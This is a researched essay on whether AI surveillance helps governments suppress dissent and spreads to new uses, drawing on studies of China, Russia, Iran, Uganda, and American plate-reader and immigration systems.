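AI surveillance helps a government stay in power only if it stops people from organising against it. This is hard to measure, because people who aren't protesting may be content or afraid. Governments also buy the most surveillance where they expect the most trouble, so heavily watched places could have more protests than others even if surveillance reduced protest. Most of the studies that deal with this problem are about China, which buys a lot of surveillance technology and publishes many of its contracts.

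### Repression before the protest

Messaging apps can help protesters find each other and help the police identify them. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a mathematical model of which side gains more from such technology. In the model, a government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, such as surveillance, censorship and early arrests, while an opposition group simultaneously chooses how much effort to put into organising. The government falls only if it fails to stop the group early and the group's campaign then succeeds. Better technology makes both preventive repression and organising easier.

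In their worked example, *r* is the chance that the government stops the group early, and *p* is the chance that the group would win if nobody stopped it. The government therefore falls with probability *p*(1 − *r*). Holding power adds 1 to either side's payoff, while effort reduces the government's payoff by *r*²/2*t* and the group's by *p*²/2*t*, where *t* is the level of technology. Each side chooses the effort that maximizes its expected payoff, which gives *r* = *tp* for the government and *p* = *t*(1 − *r*) for the group. Together these give *r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²).

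| Technology (*t*) | Government stops the group early | Group would win if not stopped | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 3% |

Repression rises at every step. The government's risk of falling rises at first, because the group can also organise more easily, but then drops steeply as the group expects to be caught and tries less.

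The result depends on the assumption that the government acts before the group has organised. If the police act first, the group's effort is wasted, so more repression discourages people from organising, while more opposition leads the government to repress more. Dragu and Lupu find that preventive repression increases even if a technology helps only the opposition, because the government responds to the greater threat. If a technology helps only the government, the government's risk of falling declines from the start. They give automated face recognition as an example, since protesters have little use for it.

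The model leaves out two things that could weaken this conclusion. The chance of early detection depends only on the government's effort, so opponents can use technology to organise but not to hide, as they could with encryption. Repression also never provokes loyal citizens into opposition. In addition, *t* has no unit, so nobody can say whether a real country is at 0.58 or 3.

If the model is right, a fall in police killings may mean that the government has become better at preventing protests, not that it respects its people more. Early successes by activists can also mislead, because governments are sometimes slower to learn a new tool but can then spend far more on it, as Dragu and Lupu note in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022).

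### What Chinese police bought after unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether Chinese authorities buy facial recognition to control unrest, and whether it works. They took 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They compared these with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019, which included about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

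Police bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations. On the study's averages, about 18 extra events of unrest led to roughly 0.7 extra contracts, in prefectures that typically signed 1.7 per quarter.

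A fast-growing city might have both more unrest and more money for AI, so a correlation between the two does not by itself show that unrest caused the purchases. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside officials' control. They took 18 measurements, such as rainfall and wind speed, and used an algorithm to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest, given whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. When they counted only the unrest that the weather predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

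This method works only if the weather affects purchases through unrest alone. A storm could also damage the local economy and change what officials can afford, but controlling for local income and government revenue made little difference to the results. Weather without unrest elsewhere did not predict purchases.

Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is some of the only direct evidence on whether AI lets rulers depend on fewer people. Departments only partly reduced their reliance on officers, whom they still needed to interpret the results and make arrests. In *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen likewise describe a system that combines digital technology with grassroots organisations.

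### Did unrest fall?

Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually brings people out to protest had less effect where the police already owned more facial recognition AI. They used weather because the places that bought the most AI already had the most unrest, so simply counting later protests would have been misleading. They found that a stock of AI one standard deviation larger reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, so conditions that would have led to 20 extra unrest events led to about 15. The reduction was at least half when police had both AI and more cameras, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

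Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. This makes it less likely that places with more police AI were simply better governed.

The estimate for AI alone is imprecise. In the simplest version of the test, the plausible range runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. There are other reasons for caution:

- Weather is random, but purchases are not. A police force that buys AI may also recruit informers or put pressure on employers. The researchers checked police hiring and local leaders' career incentives, neither of which explained the result, but they could not check everything.
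- The unrest data come from news reports, and police who are good at finding protesters may also be good at keeping protests out of the news. The researchers found similar totals in reports from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster.
- The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments. These make up almost 40 percent of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, the region with the harshest surveillance.

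The result also concerns how strongly unrest responded to the weather, not how much unrest there was. In the test that combined AI and cameras, prefectures with larger stocks had more unrest when the weather was average, perhaps because the police had bought the equipment expecting trouble. The study is good evidence that facial recognition can stop some protests from starting, but it does not show that heavily watched places became calm. The researchers say they do not believe China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

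In the two years after its first contract to supply police in a restless area, a company produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The gain was larger than for companies that won contracts from other public bodies in equally restless areas, so political connections or government money alone probably don't explain it. Access to police data may help explain it, since a company can use what it learns from millions of faces in its other products. The suppliers also became more likely to export. Counting products doesn't measure their quality, but the results suggest that repression helped pay for technology that made more repression possible.

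### Arrests in place of benefits

A dictator can punish opponents or give people benefits to keep them content, which political scientists call co-optation. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that the choice depends on what the dictator knows. A dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied people has to spend money on everyone, in the hope that the mildly dissatisfied will not join the opposition. Arresting the committed few is cheaper if he can identify them.

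Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme. Its first phase linked population databases to internet monitoring and identity scanners in hotels and stations. If someone on a watch list booked a train to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. Xu compared how spending changed in the roughly 40 prefectures that had finished this phase by 2005 and the roughly 280 that finished later.

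Counties in the early group increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 11.6 percent more than the others. The difference was 3.6 percent under a method that allows for earlier spending, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits. Welfare spending grew more slowly in the early group, leaving a shortfall of about 31 million yuan per county, compared with about 29 million yuan of extra security spending. Spending on agriculture also grew more slowly, but there was no clear difference in education spending.

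The second phase added street cameras, and police completed trial systems in about 660 counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political detentions using a database kept by a United States congressional commission, which had 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017. The cameras led to about 0.1 extra detentions per county each year, when the average was 0.13, so the rate nearly doubled. That is only about 60 more known detentions a year across all the trial counties, though the database surely misses many.

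The evidence for more repression is better than the evidence for less co-optation. The number of hospital beds grew 2.4 percent less in counties with cameras than elsewhere, but the cameras had no clear effect on welfare centres or school enrolment. Xu also counts harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops as signs of government support for farmers, although a poor cotton harvest can have many causes. The police ministry had praised the early prefectures for excellent work, so their police may have been unusually ambitious. The spending data end in 2007, two years after those prefectures finished.

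By 2017 the difference in detentions had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most active dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation. If people were hiding, the government had silenced its opponents without identifying them.

Most of this surveillance did not involve modern AI. Xu's study is therefore evidence about what governments do when they can identify opponents more easily, and AI should make that easier still. Xu's later experiments and national survey, summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), found that digital surveillance also deters people from taking part in politics. Xu expects it to spread without much resistance because it is less intrusive than a human informer. By contrast, Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that the effect of surveillance on everyday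 obedience wears off as people get used to being watched and reassess the risk of breaking the rules. If so, studies that cover only a few years will exaggerate the lasting effect.

### Language models in Chinese censorship and policing

Older censorship software looks for banned words, and Chinese internet users have long avoided it with puns and historical allusions. A language model is harder to fool because it can consider context. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 texts for a language model to screen for sensitive content. The texts included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police, and a remark about losing power that used the proverb "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter". Nobody has established who built the system.

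There is also evidence of people using American models to build surveillance tools. Hussain and Vincent cite a February 2025 OpenAI report about China-linked accounts that the company had banned. Their users had asked ChatGPT to fix code and write sales pitches for a tool that searched social media for human rights demonstrations and was meant to pass the results to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025, OpenAI described another user, who wanted help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and warn of Uyghurs whom the police considered high-risk.

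These cases are good evidence that officials and contractors want language models for censorship and policing, but a sales pitch or proposal may never lead to a working system. The cases also do not show that the models have made people less likely to protest, and nobody has yet published a study of language models comparable to *AI-tocracy*.

### Faces in Moscow and Tehran

Moscow's metro uses a facial recognition system called Sfera, which the authorities presented as a convenient way to pay fares. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 police had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many former protesters also said police had arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had begun. This is the preventive repression that Dragu and Lupu describe. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and security services from its limits.

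Nikolay Glukhin was one of the people police traced through the metro. In 2019 he travelled with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and a court fined him. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, but Russia had already left the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs.

Ordinary policing still accounted for most arrests. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political detentions, counted more than 19,000 in 2022 over opposition to the war in Ukraine. Officers arrested many of those people on the spot, in streets and squares. The cameras may have mattered mainly because they helped police find people who had already gone home, and made others expect to be found too.

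Iran has used cameras to enforce its rules on women's dress. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that the authorities had installed facial recognition at the entrance of a Tehran university to find women without headscarves. Police and approved members of the public could also use an app to report a car carrying an unveiled woman. The car's owner would then get a text warning that police might impound it.

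Yet many women in Tehran continued to go out unveiled, and in December 2024 the government shelved a stricter headscarf law. The technology made it easy to identify a woman and send her a warning, but when very many women break the same rule, a government has to punish a large number of them to restore obedience. Surveillance seems better suited to isolating a few organisers than to reversing a widespread change in behaviour.

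### Protests that surveillance did not prevent

On 24 November 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people by the official count. Many Chinese people believed that pandemic restrictions had trapped the victims or delayed the firefighters. Within days, crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and at dozens of universities. Many held up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called for President Xi Jinping to step down. The government abandoned most of the restrictions on 7 December, partly because of the protests and partly because the virus was already spreading quickly.

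China probably had the most extensive surveillance system in the world at the time. It did not stop these protests, but it helped the police afterwards. They used phone location data to find people who had been nearby, searched phones for foreign messaging apps, and detained some participants weeks later.

The protests of November 2022 count against the view that surveillance makes protest impossible. They count less against Dragu and Lupu's model, which gives only probabilities and concerns groups that try to organise. Millions of people already shared a grievance, and police had few organisers to arrest beforehand. No lasting opposition group came out of the protests, as one would expect from the model.

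Smaller protests are common in China. The China Dissent Monitor, a project of the American organisation Freedom House, recorded about 1,400 in the third quarter of 2025, roughly 45 percent more than a year earlier. Most involved workers or homeowners with local complaints. The authorities may tolerate some of them because such protests reveal problems without threatening the government.

### When rulers believe their own data

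Rulers who frighten people also make it harder to find out what those people think. Dragu and Lupu give the example of Augusto Pinochet, the Chilean dictator, who held a referendum on his rule in 1988 because he was confident of winning, but lost. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that using AI to infer people's opinions from what they do can make this problem worse, because the system learns from data that the government has already distorted.

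Suppose two districts have 100 dissidents each, and one year the police happen to find six in the first and four in the second. Software then assigns 60 percent of the officers to the first district. If each officer finds the same number of dissidents on average, six of the next ten found will be in that district, and the software will seem to have been right. The police will never learn that the districts have equal numbers of dissidents. In a democracy, journalists, courts or an opposition party might expose the mistake, though they often fail to. A dictator who has silenced them is more likely to act on the mistake.

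In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang used an experiment and Chinese censorship data and found that AI censored posts less accurately after more censorship and repression, because frightened people had left less useful information in its training data. Accuracy fell most during crises, when people began to say what they really thought. Collecting more data did not easily solve the problem.

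This argument has two limits. First, Yang also found that material from freer countries could improve the censor's accuracy, and large language models learn from text from all over the world. Second, fear changes what people write more than it changes their faces. Someone who praises the government online has the same face when a camera records her at a protest, although she can wear a mask and leave her phone at home to avoid being identified. Yang's finding therefore applies more to systems that judge opinions than to those that identify people.

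A government can also reduce the problem by allowing some criticism. Dragu and Lupu observe that China does this for certain policies, which helps it judge public support. But a complaint may become a call to protest faster than officials expect, as it did after the Ürümqi fire.

### When prevention fails

Iran's government resorted to mass violence in January 2026. Protests over the collapse of the currency had started in Tehran's bazaar in late December and spread across the country. The authorities cut off the internet on 8 January, and security forces shot large numbers of protesters. The government acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups gave much higher figures.

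Shutting down the internet made it harder for people to organise and to show the world what was happening, but it also cut the government off from much of the online information that digital surveillance relies on. Cameras may have helped the police find some participants later. But to clear the streets, the government needed thousands of men willing to shoot, as China's leaders did in 1989.

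## Do surveillance systems spread beyond their first purpose?

Governments can put a surveillance system to new uses, sell it abroad, or bring it home from a war or an occupation. Any of these could help make coercion routine, because people may accept a system for one purpose and the authorities may then use it for another without asking them. But some systems never spread, and several governments have switched theirs off.

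### Six systems compared

Sania and colleagues studied which features of AI systems help any of six authoritarian practices, such as detaining people before they have done anything or keeping safeguards that exist only on paper. They expected the answer to differ between democracies and autocracies. Using sources such as contracts, audits, leaked documents and news reports, they followed six systems through ten stages, from the first idea through purchase, testing and launch to the system's current state.

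The features were not clearly tied to type of government. For example, police in the United States, Britain, China and Russia had all connected their systems to other databases. The researchers found that American police, like Lavender's users, could easily ignore oversight rules. Officers must record a reason for each search of the number-plate network, but many enter something too vague for an auditor to use.

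The study is about features, not spread, but its cases can be sorted by whether a system gained a new coercive use:

| System | Country | Stated purpose | New coercive use | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock plate readers | United States | Solving local crime | Tracking immigrants and protesters | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding wanted people | None reported | Expanding |
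| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud | None reported | Withdrawn |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifying militants | None reported | Reportedly out of use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Preventing terrorism | Vetting for jobs, welfare and labour schemes | Expanding |
| Sfera | Russia | Modernising the metro | Detaining protesters | Expanding |

Three of the six systems clearly spread to new purposes, but this sample can't be used to estimate how often systems spread. The researchers chose systems with plenty of public information in English, which favours those that journalists already found alarming. They also looked only for features that help authoritarian practices, and left features that restrain them for later work. Systems that share a feature can also do very different things to people. For example, a British police van and a Chinese platform that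 helps to fill detention camps both draw on several databases. The study is better evidence of how systems spread than of the claim that democracies and autocracies are equally likely to let them spread.

### The platform in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in the far west of China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. After deadly riots there in 2009, officials met and decided that the police had missed the warning signs because their databases were unconnected. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) cites three engineers who worked for the regional government and described the meetings to the Associated Press. Officials set out to combine records from banks, railways and phone companies, and asked for information on suspicious people's relatives going back three generations. In 2016 CETC, a state-owned military contractor,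 announced that it would build a program to predict terrorism from everyday behaviour. CETC supplied the police with a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform.

Outsiders know a good deal about the platform because researchers obtained the phone app that officials used with it. A German security company took the app apart for Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that it prompted officials to record details ranging from the colour of a person's car to their height in centimetres. The central system also received data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters, parcel deliveries and devices that detect nearby phones. It alerted officials when someone used more electricity than normal, used a phone registered to somebody else, or left their home district without permission. The app treated 51 internet tools as suspicious,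 including WhatsApp, and had a category for people who avoided their neighbours and seldom used the front door.

The researchers could not log in or see the central system, so they know what officials had to report but not exactly how the platform chose people. Sania and colleagues found that it combined sophisticated cameras, some with software for detecting Uyghur faces, with simple rules for deciding whom to detain, so it used machine learning mostly for surveillance.

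In one week in June 2017, the Integrated Joint Operation Platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's secret *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin*, which leaked in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" in the camps and put 706 in criminal detention. About two thirds of those flagged were therefore detained, more than 2,300 people a day. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to the ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that published them. The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance against terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnic group.

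Another leaked file, from Aksu prefecture, lists more than 2,000 detainees with the reasons for holding them. Human Rights Watch (2020) checked it in several ways, including by asking Uyghurs abroad, who recognised 18 names as immediate relatives. One woman, "Ms. T", was in a camp because the platform had flagged four calls from a foreign number. When the researchers rang the number, her sister answered. Officials had cited terrorism or extremism for about 10 percent of the detainees, but did not accuse any of those people of committing or planning violence.

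The platform supplied far more suspects than police could have found by hand, but the number of people in the camps depended on what the party leadership demanded. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that local offices had arrest quotas, and that after a while they picked up drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people who were lazy. Later, when the officials were exhausted, they asked people leading questions and recorded that everything was fine. A government with those quotas would probably have filled many of the places in the camps even without the software.

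Other parts of government then began using the platform's data. By 2018 and 2019 officials were using it to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and to choose politically reliable people for schemes that send Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion. The platform was also connected to a database of second-hand car sales. This may be less a case of function creep than it appears, because Human Rights Watch concluded that catching real terrorists was never a central goal. If the aim was always to control the whole population, then checking who gets welfare was part of the original plan, and the official description of that plan was too narrow.

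The design has also moved to other regions. CETC won a contract worth about $43 million for a similar platform in Ningxia, home to many Hui Muslims. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) finds the same surveillance architecture in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Its evidence includes more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). They are good evidence of what officials bought, but not of how heavily police used it. Policing methods also moved into Xinjiang, whose dense network of street-corner police stations came from Tibet with the party secretary who had introduced them there.

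### From stolen cars to immigrants and protesters

Flock Safety, an American company founded in 2017, first sold number-plate cameras to neighbourhoods worried about burglary. The cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads the plates and notes features such as make and colour. Police get an alert when a stolen car passes, and can search past sightings of any car. Sania and colleagues report that the cameras are in more than 6,000 American cities. Each customer owns its data but can share it, so an officer in Texas can search records from cameras in Illinois.

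Sharing camera data between police forces made new uses easy. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that an officer in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman, and had written that she'd had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, though records later showed that his deputies had also asked prosecutors about charging her. Other local officers ran searches on behalf of federal immigration agents, and some California forces shared data with those agents despite a state law against it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined about 12 million searches from late 2024 and most of 2025, and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests.

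Hundreds of searches out of 12 million is a tiny share, and most of the rest were probably about ordinary crime. But officers who type "investigation" as their reason could be looking for anyone, so the true share is unknown. Even a few searches can also frighten people who are considering going to a protest.

*Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026) reports that Pflugerville, Texas, cancelled its $87,500 contract after a resident discovered that 459 outside agencies had searched the local cameras 1.6 million times, an average of about 3,500 searches each. Few of those officers were probably interested in Pflugerville, since one nationwide search covers every town that shares its data. Still, outside agencies were searching cameras that the council had bought for its own police.

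### Towns that took the cameras down

Pflugerville was one of many places to drop Flock. The campaign group Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties that had done so since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). In July, before that surge, the American Civil Liberties Union had counted more than 55 localities in the past year (Curl, 2026, *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*), many of them worried about access by federal immigration officials. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions and contracts that councils let lapse. It dates each from the vote or announcement, so some of the cameras may have stayed on for a while afterwards.

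Larger cities followed in the autumn. San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off its cameras, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026). Columbus, Ohio, decided in December not to renew its contract after a year of allegations of misuse, according to Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026).

Cities that drop Flock do not always give up plate readers. *Cities Drop Flock, Expand Surveillance With Axon* (Kyrylenko, 2026) describes cities that replaced Flock with systems from Axon, a company best known for Tasers and body cameras. Other cities did stop. Tempe, Arizona, switched off all 33 of its readers and said it would not hire another company (Centers, 2026, *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*). Albany, California, let its Flock contract end and turned down a smaller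 one with Motorola (Aleksey, 2026, *Flock is out*). In Alexandria, Virginia, the police chief cancelled the contract, and the council planned to debate rules for any future surveillance technology. The vice mayor said the city was not just changing suppliers (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday*). Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 214 bought a substitute, so it is hard to say whether Americans are rejecting plate readers or one company.

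Sania and colleagues had argued that a fragmented system like Flock's is especially hard to dismantle because no single authority is responsible for it. The cancellations suggest that fragmentation also helps opponents. They can win in a town council, where the contract is small and comes up for renewal, without having to win in Congress. But 214 departures are less than 4 percent of 6,000, and residents of a town without cameras still drive through towns that have them.

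When towns leave a data-sharing network, the percentage of sharing lost can be larger than the percentage of towns that leave. Suppose 100 towns all share data with each other, which makes 4,950 pairs. If 10 towns leave, 4,005 pairs remain, so losing 10 percent of the towns removes 19 percent of the sharing. But an officer in one of the remaining towns can still search 90 percent of the cameras.

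In late 2026, Flock's cameras were routine in thousands of places but not fully normal. Police chiefs now had to defend them, and many towns had dropped them after their use was exposed. Opposition came from both left and right. The reporter Sam Biddle says in The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) that "the entire political spectrum" hates the cameras. That is an exaggeration, since thousands of councils still pay for them, but two of the reports quoted above come from conservative outlets.

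### Immigration enforcement

Critics who rely on local politics have less influence over ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, because it answers to the president. In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a platform meant to help choose whom to arrest, track people who leave the country and manage deportations. ICE agents also have a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a stranger's face with about 200 million government images. It uses technology that the border agency developed to check travellers at airports and border crossings. According to an internal document, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, including those of American citizens.

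Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had told his staff they treated a match from the app as definitive, even when a birth certificate showed the person was American. If so, ICE had made automation bias a rule. In one case before an Oregon court, the app had given two different names for the same woman.

ICE has also sought data that other agencies collected for different reasons, such as the addresses of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. A federal judge blocked the sharing for 20 states in August 2025, but ruled in December that ICE could have basic details, including addresses. Such sharing may also affect people ICE never arrests. An immigrant may keep a sick child, even one who is an American citizen, away from the hospital because she fears that its forms will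 help agents find her.

Defenders reasonably reply that Congress made it ICE's job to find people who are in the country illegally, so using better tools for that job is not a change of purpose. That is true of ImmigrationOS but much less true of medical records and airport photographs, which people handed over for other purposes.

### Moscow's cameras

Moscow police were already using Sfera, the metro's facial recognition system, to search for wanted people in 2020, a year before passengers could pay with their faces. That spring, the city used its street cameras to catch people breaking pandemic quarantine. Police later used the cameras to detain protesters, and in 2023 Moscow's military recruitment chief said the cameras would help find men avoiding conscription.

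Each step had a justification that some Russians would have accepted, and the last two served the war in Ukraine. The system also grew by taking in data from elsewhere. According to Sania and colleagues, it draws on passport and public service records, and developers trained its software partly on images from an app that people used to expose strangers' identities. In 2019, when the official purpose of face recognition was still fighting ordinary crime, Russian activists went to court to stop it, but they lost.

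### Who buys, and who sells

The best data on exports come from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Beraja and colleagues, who also studied Chinese police purchases. The paper covers international deals for facial recognition and other advanced technologies. Chinese companies made 201 of the facial recognition deals, and American companies, in second place, made 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy facial recognition from China. The researchers found no such tendency in purchases of American AI or other advanced Chinese technology, so the pattern does not simply reflect which countries trade with China. Autocracies and weak democracies were also especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, and their purchases tended to coincide with a decline in the quality of their political institutions.

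The study does not establish that Chinese cameras make countries less free. A president who has decided to crush the opposition may weaken the courts and buy cameras in the same year, in which case that decision explains both. The study of Chinese cities used the weather to separate causes from effects, but this one has no comparable method. Counting deals also gives a pilot project at one airport the same weight as a system for a capital city. The study therefore provides good evidence about who wants the technology and when, but much weaker evidence about its effects.

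Uganda's government bought a network of Huawei cameras for about $126 million after a series of murders, and presented it as a way to fight crime. In November 2020, the arrest of the opposition candidate Bobi Wine set off protests in which more than 50 people died. Police later said the cameras had helped them find some of the more than 800 people they arrested. The technology had moved to a new country and then to a new purpose within about two years.

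Claims that China exports the whole Xinjiang model need more proof. Franco (2026) makes that argument about the Taliban in *Beijing’s Uyghur Surveillance Model Is Being Exported to Afghanistan*. Kabul has tens of thousands of cameras, many of them Chinese. But Xinjiang was different because it combined linked databases, hundreds of thousands of officials visiting homes and a chain of camps, and a government can't get most of that by importing equipment.

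Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, found at least 75 countries using AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Liberal democracies were more likely to use it than closed autocracies, probably because they are richer. Feldstein did not try to separate abusive uses from legitimate ones, so the survey measures the spread of the tools, not the spread of repression.

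China bought surveillance technology before it began selling it. Kang describes 25 years in which American companies sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance firms. In 2009 IBM worked with a Chinese defence contractor, Huadi, on the Golden Shield, the police programme that Xu studied. A month after that year's riots in Xinjiang, IBM promised officials in a pamphlet that they could "prevent problems before they happen". According to Associated Press findings in The Denver Gazette, a former IBM agent, Landasoft, later copied IBM's i2 analysis software as the basis for a platform that tagged hundreds of thousands of people in Xinjiang as potential terrorists. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and has no record of selling i2 to Xinjiang's police. Most of the companies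 that replied to the Associated Press said they had obeyed export laws.

European companies sold to China too. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that a French firm, now called Idemia, had supplied face recognition to Shanghai's police. American sales fell sharply after 2019, when the United States imposed sanctions over Xinjiang, but by then Chinese companies could replace much of what they had bought. Sanctions imposed that late mostly change which companies earn the money. Chinese companies now sell to Iran and Russia.

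These systems are often used on people other than those the sales brochures describe. Kang reports on the Yangs, a farming family in eastern China in a dispute over an acre and a half of land. More than a dozen cameras surround their house, and police receive their train bookings and messages. Over a few years they have tried about 20 times to go to Beijing to complain, and masked men have stopped them, often before they set out.

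Israeli companies sell phone-hacking tools, spyware and face recognition, and some have advertised their products as proven in the field. AnyVision, now called Oosto, supplied face recognition for checkpoints between Israel and the West Bank and sold similar software to shops, casinos and airports abroad. In *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023), the journalist Antony Loewenstein argues that Israel tests weapons and surveillance on Palestinians and then exports them. The companies' marketing supports his argument, but it is less clear that the occupation was necessary to develop the technology, because Chinese, Japanese and American companies built competitive face recognition without one.

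### The boomerang

Two writers made the classic argument that states later use methods of foreign rule at home, though both wrote more about attitudes than equipment. In *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950), the Martinican poet and politician Aimé Césaire wrote that Nazism had done to Europeans what Europe had long done to colonised peoples, and that Europeans had excused such treatment until they became its victims. Hannah Arendt also wrote of a boomerang effect in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She argued that colonial officials learned to rule by decree over people they considered racially inferior, and that those habits prepared the way for totalitarian government in Europe.

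The economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall argue in *Perfecting Tyranny* (2014) that intervening abroad lets a government experiment with methods of control that courts and voters would stop at home. When the intervention ends, people return with new skills, along with agencies organised around those skills and equipment that no longer has a use. Their examples include Ralph Van Deman, an American officer who helped run a system of informers and files on Filipinos after the United States seized the Philippines. In 1917 he set up the army's military intelligence section, which then spied on American radicals and labour organisers.

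*The Imperial Origins of American Policing* (2020), by the sociologist Julian Go, draws on archives and statistics on city police forces in the early twentieth century. Go found that many forces had borrowed tactics and organisation from the army that ruled the colonies, often through police chiefs who had served in it and compared minorities at home with colonial subjects. August Vollmer, the police chief of Berkeley, California, had fought in the Philippines. He made his officers a mobile force and marked crimes on maps with pins, and other cities copied him. He was also liberal for his time, wanting police to go to university and disliking beatings. The borrowed methods made policing more efficient, which could serve good or bad purposes.

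Go calls this only one possible route to militarised police. The theory's main difficulty is that people who look for methods that came home will find some, but they seldom list the ones that stayed abroad. American forces ran villages, rationed food and moved whole populations in the Philippines and Vietnam, and hardly any of that reached American cities.

### Which AI systems made the journey?

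The clearest modern case is citywide aerial surveillance, which spread from Iraq to Baltimore. Ross McNutt, a former air force officer, helped develop cameras that could film an entire city in Iraq, so that analysts could trace a bomber back to where he had set out. His company flew a plane with similar cameras over Baltimore in 2016, and residents found out only when a magazine reported it. The city tried again openly in 2020, filming about 90 percent of its area in daylight. People appeared as single dots, but analysts could follow a dot to a house. The city dropped the programme in early 2021, and a few months later a federal appeals court ruled that the tracking probably violated the constitution.

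Palantir's methods spread from business to war and then to policing, so its history only partly fits the boomerang pattern. Its founders adapted methods that PayPal had used to detect fraud. The company then took investment from the CIA's venture fund, sold software to American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and went on to work for police departments and ICE.

Many other AI systems moved in the opposite direction, from civilian to military use. Project Maven began with image recognition that civilian researchers had developed. Clearview sold its face search to American police before it offered it to Ukraine. Anduril, a weapons company, started with surveillance towers on the Mexican border and later sold drones and other weapons to the military. Civilians were already using language models for tasks such as homework before officers used them to plan strikes.

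Privacy International's *Blurring the Line* argues that military technology is "seeping into our daily lives" and that the same companies now build tools for war and run public services. The second point is stronger. If a company sells the same product to armies, border agencies and police, the product doesn't have to be brought home from military use, so a parliament has no such transfer to block. Coyne and Hall's theory would then matter less for equipment and more for people. An officer who has spent two years approving names on a screen may come home believing that this is how to find dangerous people.

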